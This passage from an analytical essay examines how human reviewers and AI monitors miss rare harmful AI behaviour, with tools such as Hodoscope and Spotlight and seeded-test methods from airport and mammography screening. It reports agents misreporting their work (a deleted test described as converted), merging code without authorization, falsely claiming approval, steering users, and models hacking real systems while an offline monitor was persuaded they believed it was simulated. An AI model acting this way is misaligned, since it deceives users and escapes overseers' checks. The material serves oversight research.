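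The same Risk Report describes a longer failure, in which suspicious conversations never reached reviewers. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that classifiers meant to stop models from helping people build biological weapons did not run on contractors' conversations from May 2025 to April 2026. According to the essay on the Risk Report, the setting that disabled blocking also disabled the classifiers' logs. Reviewers therefore received no flags from 133 million conversations, the same result they would have seen if every conversation had been safe.

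Anthropic later used Claude Sonnet 5 to scan the conversations it had kept. People read 62 that the scan marked as high-risk, leaving out those from deliberate safety tests, and found none that gave an attacker usable help. People still read only about one in two million of the conversations, so the conclusion about the rest depends on Sonnet 5's scan.

### What an average leaves out

The average score on a dashboard can also hide rare failures. Suppose an automated grader scores 10,000 outputs from 0 (total failure) to 1 (complete success). If ten outputs that would have scored 1 instead score 0, the mean falls by 0.001, which may not show on a dashboard that rounds to two decimal places.

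Showing more decimal places wouldn't solve the problem. If scores have a standard deviation of 0.2, the mean of 10,000 outputs has a standard error of 0.2/√10,000, or 0.002, so chance alone would often move the mean by more than the ten failures did. It would take 100 complete failures to trigger an alarm set for a drop of 0.01 in the mean, assuming nothing else changed.

The same drop of 0.001 would occur if all 10,000 outputs became very slightly worse, and a reviewer could not tell from the mean alone which had happened. Ariely's observers could see all the spots but failed to retain the individual sizes. A longer look or a clearer display might help them, but a reviewer who has only the mean needs different data, such as the number of outputs that scored below some threshold.

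A reviewer can face both problems in turn. If a dashboard lists every score instead of the mean, it shows the ten failures, but the reviewer still has to find ten zeros among 10,000 numbers.

Written summaries lose information less predictably than a mean does, because a mean gives each output the same weight, while the writer of a summary decides what to leave out. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026) gives an example from a coding session. An agent had to update a set of software tests, couldn't get one of them to work, and deleted it. It mentioned the deletion in its private reasoning, but its summary to the user left out this one important failure and said, with a green check mark, that it had converted the tests.

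### Developers and their own agents

Zhang's example came from the research organization Transluce, which studied 8,600 real coding sessions. About 2% of the sessions contained a severe case of an agent overstating its success, and about 2% contained a severe case of an agent evading oversight. Some agents merged code into a project's main version without authorization, and some falsely claimed that a reviewing agent had approved their work.

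At a rate of 2%, a developer who supervises 50 sessions would expect one severe case of overstated success. Such cases are far more common than the incidents safety reviewers look for, but still rare enough that people in search experiments miss more targets than when targets are common. Zhang's rates measure the agents' behavior, not how often the developers noticed it.

Other evidence from the companies suggests that developers don't always check closely. Pistillo and colleagues quote the system card (a safety report on a new model) for Claude Opus 4.6, where Anthropic acknowledges that teams may "accept code changes they don't fully understand". They also cite Anthropic's finding that its Claude sessions spend around 80% of their time waiting for human input. An agent does nothing while it waits, which gives developers a reason to approve its work quickly.

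Agents can also influence the people who approve their proposals. In *Who's Aligned to Whom?* (2026), an Anthropic study that Pistillo and colleagues cite, researchers secretly assigned each participant's AI agent an option to favor, and participants chose that option 86% of the time. To measure the agents' influence, we would also need to know how often participants would have chosen the same option anyway. If reviewers rely on an agent's account of its own work, reading that account carefully may not protect them.

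### The search through 481 million transcripts

In July 2026, Anthropic had to search transcripts it already held for rare incidents. Some of its models had been told during hacking exercises that they had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected them to the internet, and some had broken into real companies' systems.

Anthropic began its review on July 23 and identified three incidents the next day. It searched about 141,000 transcripts from runs in which it thought the models could have reached the internet. Because there were so many transcripts and the company wanted to disclose any incidents quickly, it relied on an AI agent's search, which missed another set of transcripts. Anthropic discovered the omission in August, while assembling records for the evaluation group METR, and found a fourth incident, from January, in the missed set.

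The company then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts, including many from training and from evaluations unrelated to hacking. A first scan for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, flagged 9.2 million transcripts, about 2% of the total. Claude reviewed these and found the four known incidents again, but no others of similar or worse severity.

People could not have done the second stage by themselves. Reading 9.2 million transcripts at one minute each would take one person more than 150,000 hours, or about 75 years of full-time work. The four incidents consisted of seven runs, or about one in every 69 million transcripts searched.

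Finding all four known incidents again is a weak test of the search. Even if they were a random sample of all such incidents, finding all four would be compatible with a true hit rate as low as about 47%. They weren't a random sample, because Anthropic's earlier searches had already found them. An incident with none of the signs the first scan checked for would not have reached Claude.

The blogger thezvi raises a more basic objection in *Anthropic Risk Report*. Anthropic argues that its risks are low partly because monitoring would reveal serious misbehavior, yet it noticed none of these incidents until events at OpenAI prompted it to look back. Anthropic has since tested newer monitors on the three incidents it first disclosed. Its live monitors, which can block an action before it happens, caught the behavior reliably. Its new offline monitors missed the most worrying case, in which Claude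 Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software library. The model's repeated reasoning that it was in a simulation persuaded the monitor.

People also accepted that reasoning too readily. In July, Anthropic described the incidents as closer to operational failures, because the models regularly referred to the internet as simulated. After rerunning parts of the transcripts with altered evidence and examining the models' internal activity, it concluded that the models had been reckless and had interpreted the evidence in ways that justified continuing. Anthropic now says it should not have made such strong claims about what Claude believed based solely on what Claude said. The reviewers had found the right transcripts, but needed weeks of further work to judge them correctly.

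Outside investigators also depend on AI to read transcripts. *How reliably can AI audit AI?* (Hall and Thompson, 2026) describes METR's investigation of an incident in which OpenAI's agents hacked the AI company Hugging Face. The agents left about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long. A million tokens is roughly 750,000 words, which would take a person about 52 hours to read. METR's small team spent about $400,000 on AI analysis and still had doubts about whether its AI tools had described the agents' behavior accurately.

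### The missing miss rate

According to GovAI, OpenAI and Anthropic test whether their monitors flag synthetic attacks, which are transcripts constructed to contain harmful actions. Apollo Research has run similar tests for both companies.

As of November 2026, neither company had published a comparable test of the people who read the flagged transcripts. According to Pistillo and colleagues, Anthropic stated in its August Risk Report that it "did not run extensive evaluations of the recursive summarization and human review steps". OpenAI lists reliability standards for human reviewers as future work. Pistillo and colleagues propose testing the whole process with planted flaws.

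An invented example shows why testing the monitor is not enough. Suppose monitoring covers 95% of harmful transcripts, the monitor flags 80% of those, the filters pass on half of the flagged transcripts, and the reviewer recognizes 70% of the ones they receive as harmful. A person then catches 0.95 × 0.80 × 0.50 × 0.70, or about 27%, of all harmful transcripts. If the filters pass on only 5%, that share falls to about 2.7%, but a test of the monitor still gives 80%.

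Monitoring coverage is also uncertain. Anthropic announced in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* that it had extended offline monitoring to most other internal use of its frontier agents, which leaves some use outside it. Pistillo and colleagues report that OpenAI's agents have launched deployments with monitoring disabled.

The incidents that companies disclose can't provide a miss rate, because calculating one requires knowing how many cases people missed. Anthropic could report the notebook case only because someone eventually opened the notebook. If agents elsewhere had quietly stopped doing part of their work and nobody had checked, their companies would have nothing to disclose. A company that checks more thoroughly may also report more incidents than others, even if its agents behave better.

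Independent checks have so far been limited. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), written for METR, assessed part of the August report using only the report itself. Anthropic could veto publication but required no redactions. It has since said that it will embed outside evaluators with access comparable to its own risk assessment teams'. With that access, the evaluators could compare what reviewers passed as harmless with the original transcripts.

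## Tests of displays that make rare behavior visible

People read few of the transcripts that AI agents produce, so it matters a great deal which ones they see first. A display can move a suspicious item to the front or make it look different from the harmless items around it. Researchers have tested such displays on agent transcripts, code changes and chat replies, but have seldom measured whether the displays helped people catch more harmful behavior.

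### Comparing one group of agents with the rest

Most monitors look for kinds of misbehavior that someone has already described. Zhong and colleagues built Hodoscope to help people find kinds that no one has described yet. It compares groups of transcripts, such as those of several models working on the same tasks, and shows what one group does more often than the rest. This works if misbehavior is unevenly spread across the groups, for instance because one model has found a loophole that the others haven't.

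Hodoscope first splits each transcript into actions, such as running a command or editing a file. A language model summarizes each action in two lines of about ten words, one for what the agent did and one for its probable reason. The summaries leave out file names and other project-specific details. For example, a search for the text "def resolve" becomes "Searched the codebase for a function definition". Including these details might cause the actions to group together by project instead of by what the agent was doing.

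A second model turns each summary into an embedding, a list of 3,072 numbers that is similar for summaries with similar meanings. A standard technique called t-SNE then uses these lists to place the actions on a flat map, with similar actions close together. Hodoscope temporarily duplicates actions from the smaller groups to keep the largest group from determining the layout.

Next, Hodoscope estimates how densely each group's actions cover each part of the map. If there are K groups and f_g(p) is the density of group g at point p, the density difference is:

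Δ_g(p) = f_g(p) − [1/(K − 1)] × (sum of the other groups' densities at p)

Suppose three models take only three kinds of actions, and each kind fills an area of the same size on the map. The share of a model's actions that fall in an area can then be used as the model's density there.

| Kind of action | Model A | Model B | Model C | Difference for A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reads source files | 50% | 52% | 48% | 0 |
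| Runs tests | 45% | 47% | 51% | −4 |
| Reads the project's history | 5% | 1% | 1% | +4 |

Reading the history is the rarest of the three, but it is the only one that model A does more than the other models. Hodoscope would color that area red on A's map. The reviewer can click on points there to see the original actions and decide whether A is copying answers or just checking how the project developed.

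Hodoscope can also produce a ranked list. Each action gets a weight from 0 to 1 that rises with the density difference, and the action with the highest weight comes first. After that, Hodoscope repeatedly picks the action with the highest score:

score = weight × distance to the nearest action already picked

Suppose a history-reading action with a weight of 1 comes first. Another with the same weight, 0.2 units away, scores 0.2. A file-reading action with a weight of only 0.1 scores 0.3 if it is 3 units away, so it comes second, and the list includes a different kind of behavior.

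### How quickly the first problem appears

Zhong and colleagues tested Hodoscope on about 63,700 actions from three coding benchmarks. On Commit0, the problem was that agents copied the removed code from the project's history. On SWE-bench, agents running the model IQuest-Coder-V1 had looked up future fixes in the project's history. ImpossibleBench contains tasks that no agent can pass honestly, and the researchers compared GPT-5's behavior on those tasks with its behavior on the ordinary versions. The table gives the average position of the first problem action in the list for the group with the problem.

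| Benchmark | Share of the group's actions that were problems | Hodoscope | Random order | Clustering method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commit0 | 17.3% | 1 | 6 | 4 |
| ImpossibleBench | 1.1% | 4 | 91 | 20 |
| SWE-bench | 3.3% | 3 | 29 | 87 |

Compared with random order, Hodoscope reduced the number of actions to read by a factor of 6 to 23. It also led to the discovery of the Commit0 loophole, which nobody had reported before. When the benchmark's maintainers closed it, MiniMax-M2.5's score fell from 50.0% to 18.8%, and four other models lost about 12.5 points each. All the scores are multiples of one sixteenth, so a loss of 12.5 points is probably only two tasks, and chance may explain part of it. MiniMax-M2.5 also took almost four times as long to run after the fix, as we would expect if it had been copying code instead of writing it.

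The clustering method, HDBSCAN, did worse than random order on SWE-bench, even though the researchers used the correct answers to choose its settings. They fitted it to the other groups' actions, then ranked the suspect group's actions by how poorly they matched. But an action can match poorly either because it is a one-off or because it belongs to a habit that only one group has. HDBSCAN's ranking doesn't separate the two, whereas Hodoscope favors places where one group has many actions and the others have few.

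The researchers also tested Hodoscope with parts removed. When they removed the comparison between groups and ranked actions only by how densely a group's own actions were packed, the first problem on ImpossibleBench came at position 62 on average, though this varied widely between runs. On the other two benchmarks it still came at positions 1 and 4, so the group comparison made a large difference in only one of the three tests. When they also ignored density and picked actions far apart on the map, the first problem came at positions 11, 149 and 40, all worse than random order. Looking for the strangest individual actions can therefore be a poor way to catch an agent that misbehaves repeatedly.

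These positions assume a reviewer who recognizes every problem action, because a program identified those actions using fixed rules, such as whether the agent had edited a test file. The first 20 actions in Hodoscope's lists included only 1.2 problems on average for ImpossibleBench and 1.3 for SWE-bench, so a reviewer who mistook the first problem for routine work would often find no other among the 20.

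The reviewer would also need to know which group's list to read. The Commit0 data came from 15 models, so a reviewer with no particular model in mind would have to read at least 15 actions to see the top one for each, which is still very little reading.

Only the researchers used Hodoscope in these tests. They found each problem in under ten minutes and inspected no more than 12 actions on the map. However, two of them had helped create ImpossibleBench, so they knew what cheating on it looked like. A less experienced reviewer might look at the same red area and see nothing wrong.

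### What a group comparison can hide

If all three models in the example read the project's history in 5% of their actions, the difference between them would be zero, even if all three were copying answers. A company comparing several versions of its own model could easily have this problem, because similar training may teach them the same tricks. Comparing one model's behavior on different tasks, as in the ImpossibleBench test, avoids this problem if the model misbehaves more on some tasks than on others.

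The problems in these tests were also much more common than many harms that worry safety reviewers. If one action in 10,000 is harmful, a reviewer reading a very large set in random order will find the first after about 10,000 actions on average. Hodoscope would reduce that to about 435 if it kept its 23-fold advantage from ImpossibleBench, but the advantage might well shrink for such rare behavior. In the simplified example, a behavior that makes up 0.01% of model A's actions can raise the difference by at most 0.01 percentage points, while harmless differences in how often models run tests amount to 4 points. On a real map, tight clustering can partly compensate for a behavior's rarity, but Zhong and colleagues acknowledge that misbehavior from a single run may not form a visible cluster.

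The summaries can remove the detail that matters. In one example from the summarizer's instructions, an agent displays lines 360 to 380 of a particular file, and the recommended summary is "Read a range of lines from a source file". If an agent used the same command on a file of passwords, the action might get nearly the same summary and be grouped into a large cluster of harmless actions. The reviewer could click on that point to see the original action, but would have no reason to. Keeping all the details isn't an easy solution, because without summaries the first problem on SWE-bench came at position 31 instead of 3.

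Hodoscope treats each action separately, so it could also miss harm that comes from a combination of actions, as in the earlier example of the invoices sent to an auditor.

Cost is less of an obstacle. Processing 11,855 actions for the SWE-bench test cost about $35, or 0.3 cents per action. If each of the 100,000 transcripts that Anthropic's monitors flag in a week contained 50 actions, processing them all would cost about $15,000 at that rate. Weaker models from 2024 produced almost equally good rankings, so the cost could be lower.

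### Comparing two versions

For pictures, the simplest way to show a change is a toggle, which switches between two versions in the same place on the screen with no blank to hide the motion. A toggle works only if the two versions line up. If the new picture has shifted by a few pixels, every edge jumps when the reviewer switches, and the one changed object no longer stands out. Two pictures that an image generator made separately from the same request usually differ everywhere, so a toggle would be of little use. Text has a similar problem, since one inserted line pushes everything below it down the page. Code-review software avoids this by matching the unchanged lines before it colors the others.

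Colored lines of code are harder to use when an agent has changed hundreds of them across many files. *Rasoi* (Sahni, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) shows such changes on a map of the program, with boxes for its main parts and lines for the connections between them. The map marks which parts and connections the agent added, modified or removed. The developer can start with the whole system and zoom in on one part.

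Twelve developers used Rasoi on their own projects for a week. One asked an agent to make an Android app "more robust". The map's legend showed that something was gone, and the developer realized that the agent had deleted a warning sound for users. Another asked an agent to split a website's code into modules. The map showed no new parts, which made the developer suspicious, and running the code confirmed that the agent had broken it.

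In the website example, the developer could see from the map that the new modules were missing. Coloring the changed lines can't reveal a missing change. But the developer had to know to expect the modules, since someone who hadn't asked for any would have had no reason to worry when the map showed none.

The study doesn't show how many problems the developers would have found with ordinary tools, because it had no comparison group. Rasoi relies on the coding agent to draw the map, so if the agent misunderstands or omits part of the program, the map can contain the same error. Since the map includes only the main parts and connections, a wrong character in one command probably wouldn't appear on it.

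Ten of the 12 developers said Rasoi made them more confident in their own understanding of the program, while only two said it made them trust the agent more. Those answers fit the tool's purpose. But people in other experiments were often just as confident when they had missed defects, so the developers' confidence is weak evidence that the maps improved detection.

Reviewers can also compare a change with what the user asked for. *From Code Review to Code Critique* (Maddila, Rashik and colleagues, 2026) describes a system built at Meta that does this in three steps. A model first works out the developer's intentions from the conversation with the coding agent and related records, without seeing the code. A separate step describes the code change in plain language, without using the conversation. A model then compares the two descriptions and scores the mismatch, called drift, from 0 to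 100. In principle, this could expose a change like the deleted warning sound, since nobody had asked for its removal.

The system's drift scores differed from human scores by about 10 points on average across 118 code changes. It correctly classified 26 of the 31 changes in the most severe category of drift, but only 9 of the 25 in the next category down. Developers who saw the scores reduced drift between versions by about 6 points more than those who didn't. But they had chosen to use the interface that displayed the scores, so they may have been more careful to begin with.

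### Highlights and the rest of the page

Meta's system also includes Spotlight, which marks the parts of a large code change that most need human attention. Maddila and colleagues tested it on 208 changes in which human reviewers had found at least one real problem. Spotlight flagged 58% of them as needing a comment, compared with 24% for Meta's earlier AI reviewer. In about 10% of the changes, at least one of Spotlight's top five highlights fell on a known problem, compared with 3% for the earlier tool.

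Spotlight is therefore better than what it replaced, but it usually doesn't point to the known problem. In about 48% of these changes it raised a concern, but none of its top five highlights marked the problem. In another 42% it raised no concern. Some of the highlights that seemed wrong may have marked real defects that the human reviewers missed. The test can't count those because it treats the reviewers' comments as the correct answers.

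Highlights that are often wrong can still help, as long as reviewers don't neglect the rest of the page. Suppose a reviewer catches 40% of defects without highlights, and 80% of highlighted ones. If the highlights cover 10% of defects, the reviewer must still catch about 36% of the others to match the original 40% overall (0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.36 ≈ 0.40), so a small loss of attention to the rest of the page would cancel the benefit. If the highlights covered half the defects, the reviewer could ignore everything else and still catch 40%.

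Maddila and colleagues did not test whether people overlook more defects outside the highlights. *Same Scrutiny, More Time* (2026) comes closer to that question by tracking people's eyes as they reviewed code with planted faults. Some participants saw certain segments highlighted and labeled as the work of a fictional AI tool, while others saw the same segments unmarked. The result suggests that marking code can make people spend longer on a review without changing how closely they examine the code. But the marks only showed who had supposedly written the code, and a warning about a fault could have a stronger effect.

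There is some evidence of such an effect in AI monitors. Zhong and colleagues took six examples of cheating that they had found with Hodoscope and added them to the instructions of monitors reading ImpossibleBench transcripts. The examples helped two weaker models. But GPT-5.4-mini, when allowed to reason at length, caught 86% of the cheating without the examples and 58% with them, at a fixed false-alarm rate of 5%. Zhong and colleagues had told the monitors that the examples were not a complete list. They suggest that the examples may have made the model focus too narrowly on particular kinds of cheating.

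People may react differently from GPT-5.4-mini, but radiologists told to look for lung cancer often overlooked a large breast mass. That is a good reason to check whether highlights also make reviewers miss defects elsewhere. An experimenter could plant defects inside and outside the highlighted areas, then compare how many of the outside defects reviewers catch with the highlights on and off.

When Spotlight highlights nothing and the drift score is low, Meta lets some developers approve their own changes without another person reviewing them first. In the test, Spotlight flagged nothing in 42% of the changes with known problems, so the absence of highlights is weak evidence that a change is safe, though the drift score might catch some of the problems Spotlight missed. Meta has not traced any defects to changes approved this way. Developers later reversed 0.33% of these changes, compared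 with 0.17% of ordinary changes, but the two groups may have contained different kinds of work.

### Arranging many replies on one screen

A reviewer reading a list of chat replies has no quick way to see which one is unusual. Gero, Swoopes and colleagues (2024), in *Supporting Sensemaking of Large Language Model Outputs at Scale*, interviewed eight people who worked with language models and found that all of them read outputs by hand, often in spreadsheets. One startup founder had printed out a thousand outputs and read every one. Another interviewee emphasized finding the few problematic outliers, because preventing them was essential to keeping users' trust.

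The researchers then built several displays for reading tens to hundreds of replies. One highlights the most distinctive words in each reply, and another highlights passages that several replies share. A third uses a method called Positional Diction Clustering to match sentences that serve the same purpose in different replies.

The method starts with every sentence in its own group. It compares all pairs of sentences and begins with the pair that shares the most words relative to their length. It merges the two sentences' groups if the sentences appear at about the same point in their replies and at least 70% of the sentences in the new group come from different replies. It then moves to the next most similar pair. A sentence with no counterpart stays in its own group.

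In the grid layout, the software gives matching sentences the same color. A reply that lacks a warning found in all the others would lack the warning's color. In the other layout, called interleaved, the software splits up the replies and lists matching sentences one below another, graying out any word that matches the one directly above it.

The interleaved layout could make a harmful reply stand out even when it looks much like the harmless ones. Suppose 19 replies say "Take one tablet every six hours" and one says "Take nine tablets every six hours". The dangerous reply is easy to miss in an ordinary list, but the interleaved layout fades the repeated words and leaves "nine tablets" dark.

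This depends on the replies having similar wording. The software compares sentences word by word according to position, so if one began "You can take" and another began "Take", few of their words would line up and turn gray. Replies to unrelated questions would mostly form single-sentence groups, and the dangerous sentence would be one of many. The layout is better suited to testing one question repeatedly than to reviewing a day's conversations.

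Gero and colleagues compared their displays with a plain list in a study of 24 graduate students. The students chose one of nine versions of an email and edited it, and they compared 25 replies from GPT-3.5 with 25 from GPT-4. The researchers report that the new displays made some tasks manageable that participants had considered too difficult. But neither task involved finding one bad reply among many. Someone comparing two models mainly needs to notice what is typical of each, and people can often do that without noticing the exceptions.

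Later tools put outputs on maps. *Evalet* (2025) describes one, Policy Projector, which shows each request and its reply as a single point so that users can explore groups of similar outputs and write rules for them. A map of whole replies can lose rare details, much as an average does. If a reply's position were the average position of its 20 sentences, one harmful sentence would move it only a twentieth of the way toward the harmful part of the map. *Evalet* instead divides outputs into fragments and maps what each fragment does, with a separate map for each of the user's criteria. Hodoscope similarly splits transcripts into actions.

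### All at once or one at a time

Showing items together makes comparison easier, because the reviewer doesn't have to remember the earlier ones. It also puts an odd item next to ordinary ones, which helps most when the ordinary ones are alike. But reviewers may look at each item less closely.

In *From Tokens to Structure*, Su, Brasser and colleagues (2026) used an eye tracker to measure how 53 people read short programs. Each participant saw one program appear all at once, another character by character, and a third in meaningful pieces, such as the outline of a loop before its contents. They had 34 seconds to read each program and then answered questions about it.

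When the whole program was visible, participants' eyes stopped more often but more briefly, and jumped farther between stops. Seven participants finished early, whereas everyone stayed to the end when the code appeared gradually. One participant said that with complete programs they "jump around more and notice details less", while others liked being able to skip around. Some of the difference was inevitable, because participants couldn't jump ahead to code that hadn't appeared yet.

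Longer looks didn't clearly lead to better understanding. Participants looked longer at each spot when the code appeared in meaningful pieces than when it appeared character by character, but their comprehension scores were almost identical, at 5.00 and 4.93. The experiment also didn't ask anyone to find a defect. Its results suggest that showing code gradually makes people read it more in order and look longer at each spot. That might help them find a problem in the middle, but it also forces everyone to read at the same pace.

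The items a reviewer has already seen can also affect where they look next. In *Searching in Summary*, Knox, Pratt and Cant (2025) showed people eight tilted bars, then a new display in which they had to find the shortest bar and identify the letter inside it. Tilt was irrelevant to the search, but people responded faster when the shortest bar's tilt fell within the range of the earlier bars' tilts than when it fell outside.

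A reviewer who has just seen many ordinary outputs might likewise be slower to look at an unusual one, but this is a large extrapolation from an experiment with tilted bars. Participants also had a reason to keep the earlier bars in mind, because on a quarter of the trials they had to report the average tilt instead of searching.

The best display may differ for finding a harmful output and for judging it. A grid makes it easier to spot a picture that doesn't match the others, but Alwis and Haberman found that people's ratings of a scene often shifted slightly toward the average of the scenes around it. A reviewer could scan a grid for candidates and then open each one alone before deciding whether to report it. The reviewer would still miss any harmful picture they didn't pick out of the grid, so the number of pictures per screen would still matter. Experimenters could test the effect of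 grid size by hiding the same rare harmful pictures in grids of different sizes and in a one-at-a-time queue, with the same total review time for each.

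## Tests of procedures that keep reviewers finding rare cases

Even when a good display puts a harmful output in view, a reviewer may overlook it because such outputs are rare. Psychologists have tried many procedures to counter this low-prevalence effect, and most have failed. The most successful ones show searchers targets more often, but they mainly help people find the kinds of target they have recently seen.

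### Bursts of practice

In 2007, Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues interrupted a search for rare weapons with bursts of practice in which weapons were common. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* (Chen and Howe, 2016) describes the design. Participants first trained on 300 simulated X-rays of luggage, half of which contained a target. They then searched 1,000 bags without feedback, 2% of which contained a target. During this search, they also completed ten bursts of 40 extra bags with feedback, and half the bags in each burst contained a target.

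Participants did not miss a larger share of the rare targets than of the common ones. They also made more false alarms, so their sensitivity hardly changed. The bursts apparently kept their criterion from becoming stricter. The procedure required 400 extra bags for every 1,000 real ones. Each participant saw only about 20 rare targets.

Bursts also improved sensitivity in later studies of laboratory specialists who check cervical smears and of airport screeners. Hopkin's *Baggage Screeners Detect Danger Better with More Danger to Detect* describes the screener study. Prohibited items were rare in the first three sets of bags, common in the fourth and rare again in the fifth. Screeners found a larger share of the items in the fourth set, and the improvement carried over to the fifth. Some of the improvement may have come from practice, since the fifth set was also the last.

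Chen and Howe note that the benefit wears off over a few dozen trials. If the same were true of transcripts that take five minutes each, a reviewer would need another burst every two or three hours.

Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, tested whether the practice has to come in bursts. They asked 102 students to look for a letter T among Ls in 250 displays, 10% of which contained a T. In one condition, they added 50 displays with feedback. Some students saw these in a single burst, with a T in half of them. Others saw them scattered among the ordinary displays, with a T in every one. Both arrangements raised the hit rate on the ordinary displays by about the same amount, with almost no false alarms.

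In a second experiment, 160 students looked for either a T or an O, and the researchers varied how often each letter appeared in the extra displays. The more often a letter appeared there, the more students improved at finding it in the ordinary displays. When all the extra displays contained one letter, students got no better at finding the other.

A third experiment tracked the eyes of 32 students as they searched displays of 24 letters. When a display contained a target, the students never looked at it 17.8% of the time without the extra displays and 12.5% of the time with them. When there was no target, they looked at about 17 of the 24 letters in either case. This suggests that the extra displays helped by leading students to look first at letters that resembled the target they had seen most often, rather than to search more thoroughly.

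Feedback mattered less than the extra targets themselves. In a fourth experiment, with 81 students, extra displays without feedback still helped people find the letter that appeared in most of those displays. Becker and colleagues conclude that people respond mainly to how common a target seems. They still recommend feedback, partly because people otherwise miss about 30% of the extra targets, and the ones they miss don't make the target seem more common.

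A reviewer who practices on transcripts of agents deleting tests might therefore get better at finding deleted tests but not leaked passwords. Letters are an extreme case, because a T and an O share almost no features. Wolfe and colleagues found that a common tool helped people find a different, rare tool, but a water bottle in 44% of the bags did not help them find a gun in 1%. Becker and colleagues consider it an open question whether practice with varied weapons would help people find weapons of every kind. The same question applies to practice with varied harmful transcripts.

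### Fictitious weapons in real luggage

Airports already mix artificial targets into real baggage screening. In threat image projection, software adds a picture of a threat, such as a gun or explosive, to the X-ray of a passenger's bag. When the screener reports it, the system reveals that the threat was fake. GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, reported in 2016 that American airport managers had to check each screener's results monthly and send anyone below a target score for more training.

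There is little public evidence that projection improves detection. Becker and colleagues cite research in which detection rates rose at airports that adopted the system, compared with those that had not, and screeners said the system made their work more engaging. But airports that adopt a new system may differ from others in many ways, and the US government keeps its performance data secret. GAO also found that software problems had kept some airports from sending their results to the national database, which limited the use of those results in training.

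In batch review, seeded cases could raise the proportion of outputs that are harmful and show how many harmful outputs reviewers catch. Raising the proportion can take many seeds. If one output in 1,000 is harmful, reaching 10% takes about 110 seeds for every 1,000 real outputs.

Seeds could also give reviewers feedback about misses, which they rarely get. Caruso and colleagues describe experiments in which such feedback had strong effects. In one, Schwark and colleagues falsely told searchers that some of their correct answers were misses, which made them more willing to report targets. In another, which used a mammography task, exaggerated feedback about misses made people too willing to report targets. With seeds, a manager can tell reviewers about misses without lying to them.

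### What seeded cases measure

The share of seeds that a reviewer catches estimates the reviewer's hit rate. If a reviewer misses 3 of 20 seeds, the estimated miss rate is 15%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 3% to 38%. With 30 misses out of 200 seeds, the estimate is still 15% and the interval narrows to about 10–21%. A team that reads 50 transcripts a week, five of them seeds, needs four weeks to collect 20 results and 40 weeks to collect 200.

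A reviewer who reports every output will catch every seed, so a manager also needs to measure the false-alarm rate, which is the share of harmless outputs the reviewer reports. With this rate and the share of seeds caught, the manager can calculate the reviewer's sensitivity and criterion.

The seeds may also change the hit rate they are supposed to measure. If they improve detection by making harm seem more common, a company that tests its reviewers with seeds for a month and then removes them cannot assume that the hit rate will stay the same.

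### Seeds that mislead

A measured hit rate applies to real harm only if the seeds are about as hard to catch as real cases. Suppose half of all harmful transcripts are obvious and half are subtle, and a reviewer catches 95% of the obvious ones and 45% of the subtle ones. The true hit rate is 70%, but if all the seeds are obvious, the test will give 95%.

Seeds can also look artificial. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022), in *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, had screeners rate a representative sample of projected images for visual artifacts. They warn that artifacts and implausible scenarios could make the projection system less effective. A seeded transcript could have similar flaws, such as a tool the company doesn't use or a sudden change in the agent's writing style just before the harmful action.

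Recognizable seeds inflate the measured hit rate. If a reviewer recognizes a third of the seeds as tests and always reports those, but catches 70% of the rest, the measured hit rate is 80%.

Local staff at American airports test screeners by sending people through checkpoints with hidden threat items. In 2015, an independent contractor ran the same tests, and screeners did worse than they had on the local staff's tests. The Transportation Security Administration (TSA), which employs the screeners, then set up teams from headquarters to check the local results. In 2019, the Government Accountability Office (GAO) reported that these teams had found lower detection rates at passenger checkpoints than local testers had in each of three six-month periods. The gap was larger than the TSA's standard allowed. The exact rates are classified.

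GAO's auditors learned how screeners could recognize a test. At one airport, the official in charge of testing routinely stood at the checkpoint during tests. At another, a screener said that staff used the same bag for every test. Screeners passed every local test that the auditors watched but failed many of the headquarters tests. Test difficulty also varied because about 80 local teams built their own threat items and packed their own bags.

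A separate TSA inspection office took more precautions. Its teams told the airport's security director about a test only immediately beforehand, tested several checkpoints at once, and left after the first round because word would spread. They also threw out results from screeners who had already faced the same item. A company could similarly avoid showing a reviewer the same seed twice and hide the list of seeds from the review team. To check whether the seeds are recognizable, it could also ask reviewers, after they have made their decisions, to guess which transcripts were seeds, and see whether they guess better than chance.

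### A second reviewer

Many breast-screening programs have two radiologists read each mammogram. If two reviewers of AI outputs each catch 70% of the harmful ones and their misses are independent, both miss 9% (0.3 × 0.3), so together they catch 91%. If they miss exactly the same outputs, the pair still catches only 70%.

Real pairs should fall between these figures because some cases are hard for everyone. In the example with obvious and subtle transcripts, two reviewers who each catch 95% of the obvious ones and 45% of the subtle ones will together catch 99.75% and 69.75%, or about 85% overall, even if neither reviewer's result on a given transcript affects the other's. If neither reviewer can see a certain kind of harm, adding more reviewers with the same training won't reveal it.

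Having a second radiologist read each mammogram finds somewhat more cancers. *Impact of the second reader on screening outcome at blinded double reading* covers 99,013 mammograms, which the second radiologist read without knowing the first one's decision. The first readers found 616 cancers and recalled 2,928 women for more tests. The second readers found another 82 cancers by recalling another 612 women, 530 of whom had further tests without a cancer being detected.

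*Cost-Effectiveness of Double Reading versus Single Reading of Mammograms* gives figures that allow a rough check on whether two readers miss cancers independently. Among 28,636 women, double reading found 148 cancers (94.8%) and single reading found 137 (87.8%). Those percentages imply about 156 cancers in all, so the single reader missed 19 and double reading recovered 11 of them, or 58%. A second reader whose misses were independent of the first's would have recovered about 88% of the 19. The two readers therefore seem to have missed the same cancers more often than independent readers would, although some cancers may have been lost when the two disagreed and had to settle on one answer. The numbers are small, and the difference in cancers found per 1,000 women was not statistically significant.

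Laboratory results on double reading conflict. Wolfe and colleagues found in 2007 that when one of two searchers missed a rare target, the other tended to miss it too. Becker and colleagues cite a later experiment by Kunar and colleagues in which double reading reduced the low-prevalence effect.

Chen and Howe compared double reading against seeded cases. In the double-reading condition, pairs of observers searched the same images for a faint T, which appeared in 4% of them, and another person settled disagreements. In the seeded condition, only one observer searched each image. The observer used the time saved to search extra images that all contained a T, and received feedback on them. These extra images raised the overall prevalence to 44%. Other people then checked every T that the observer reported in the ordinary images.

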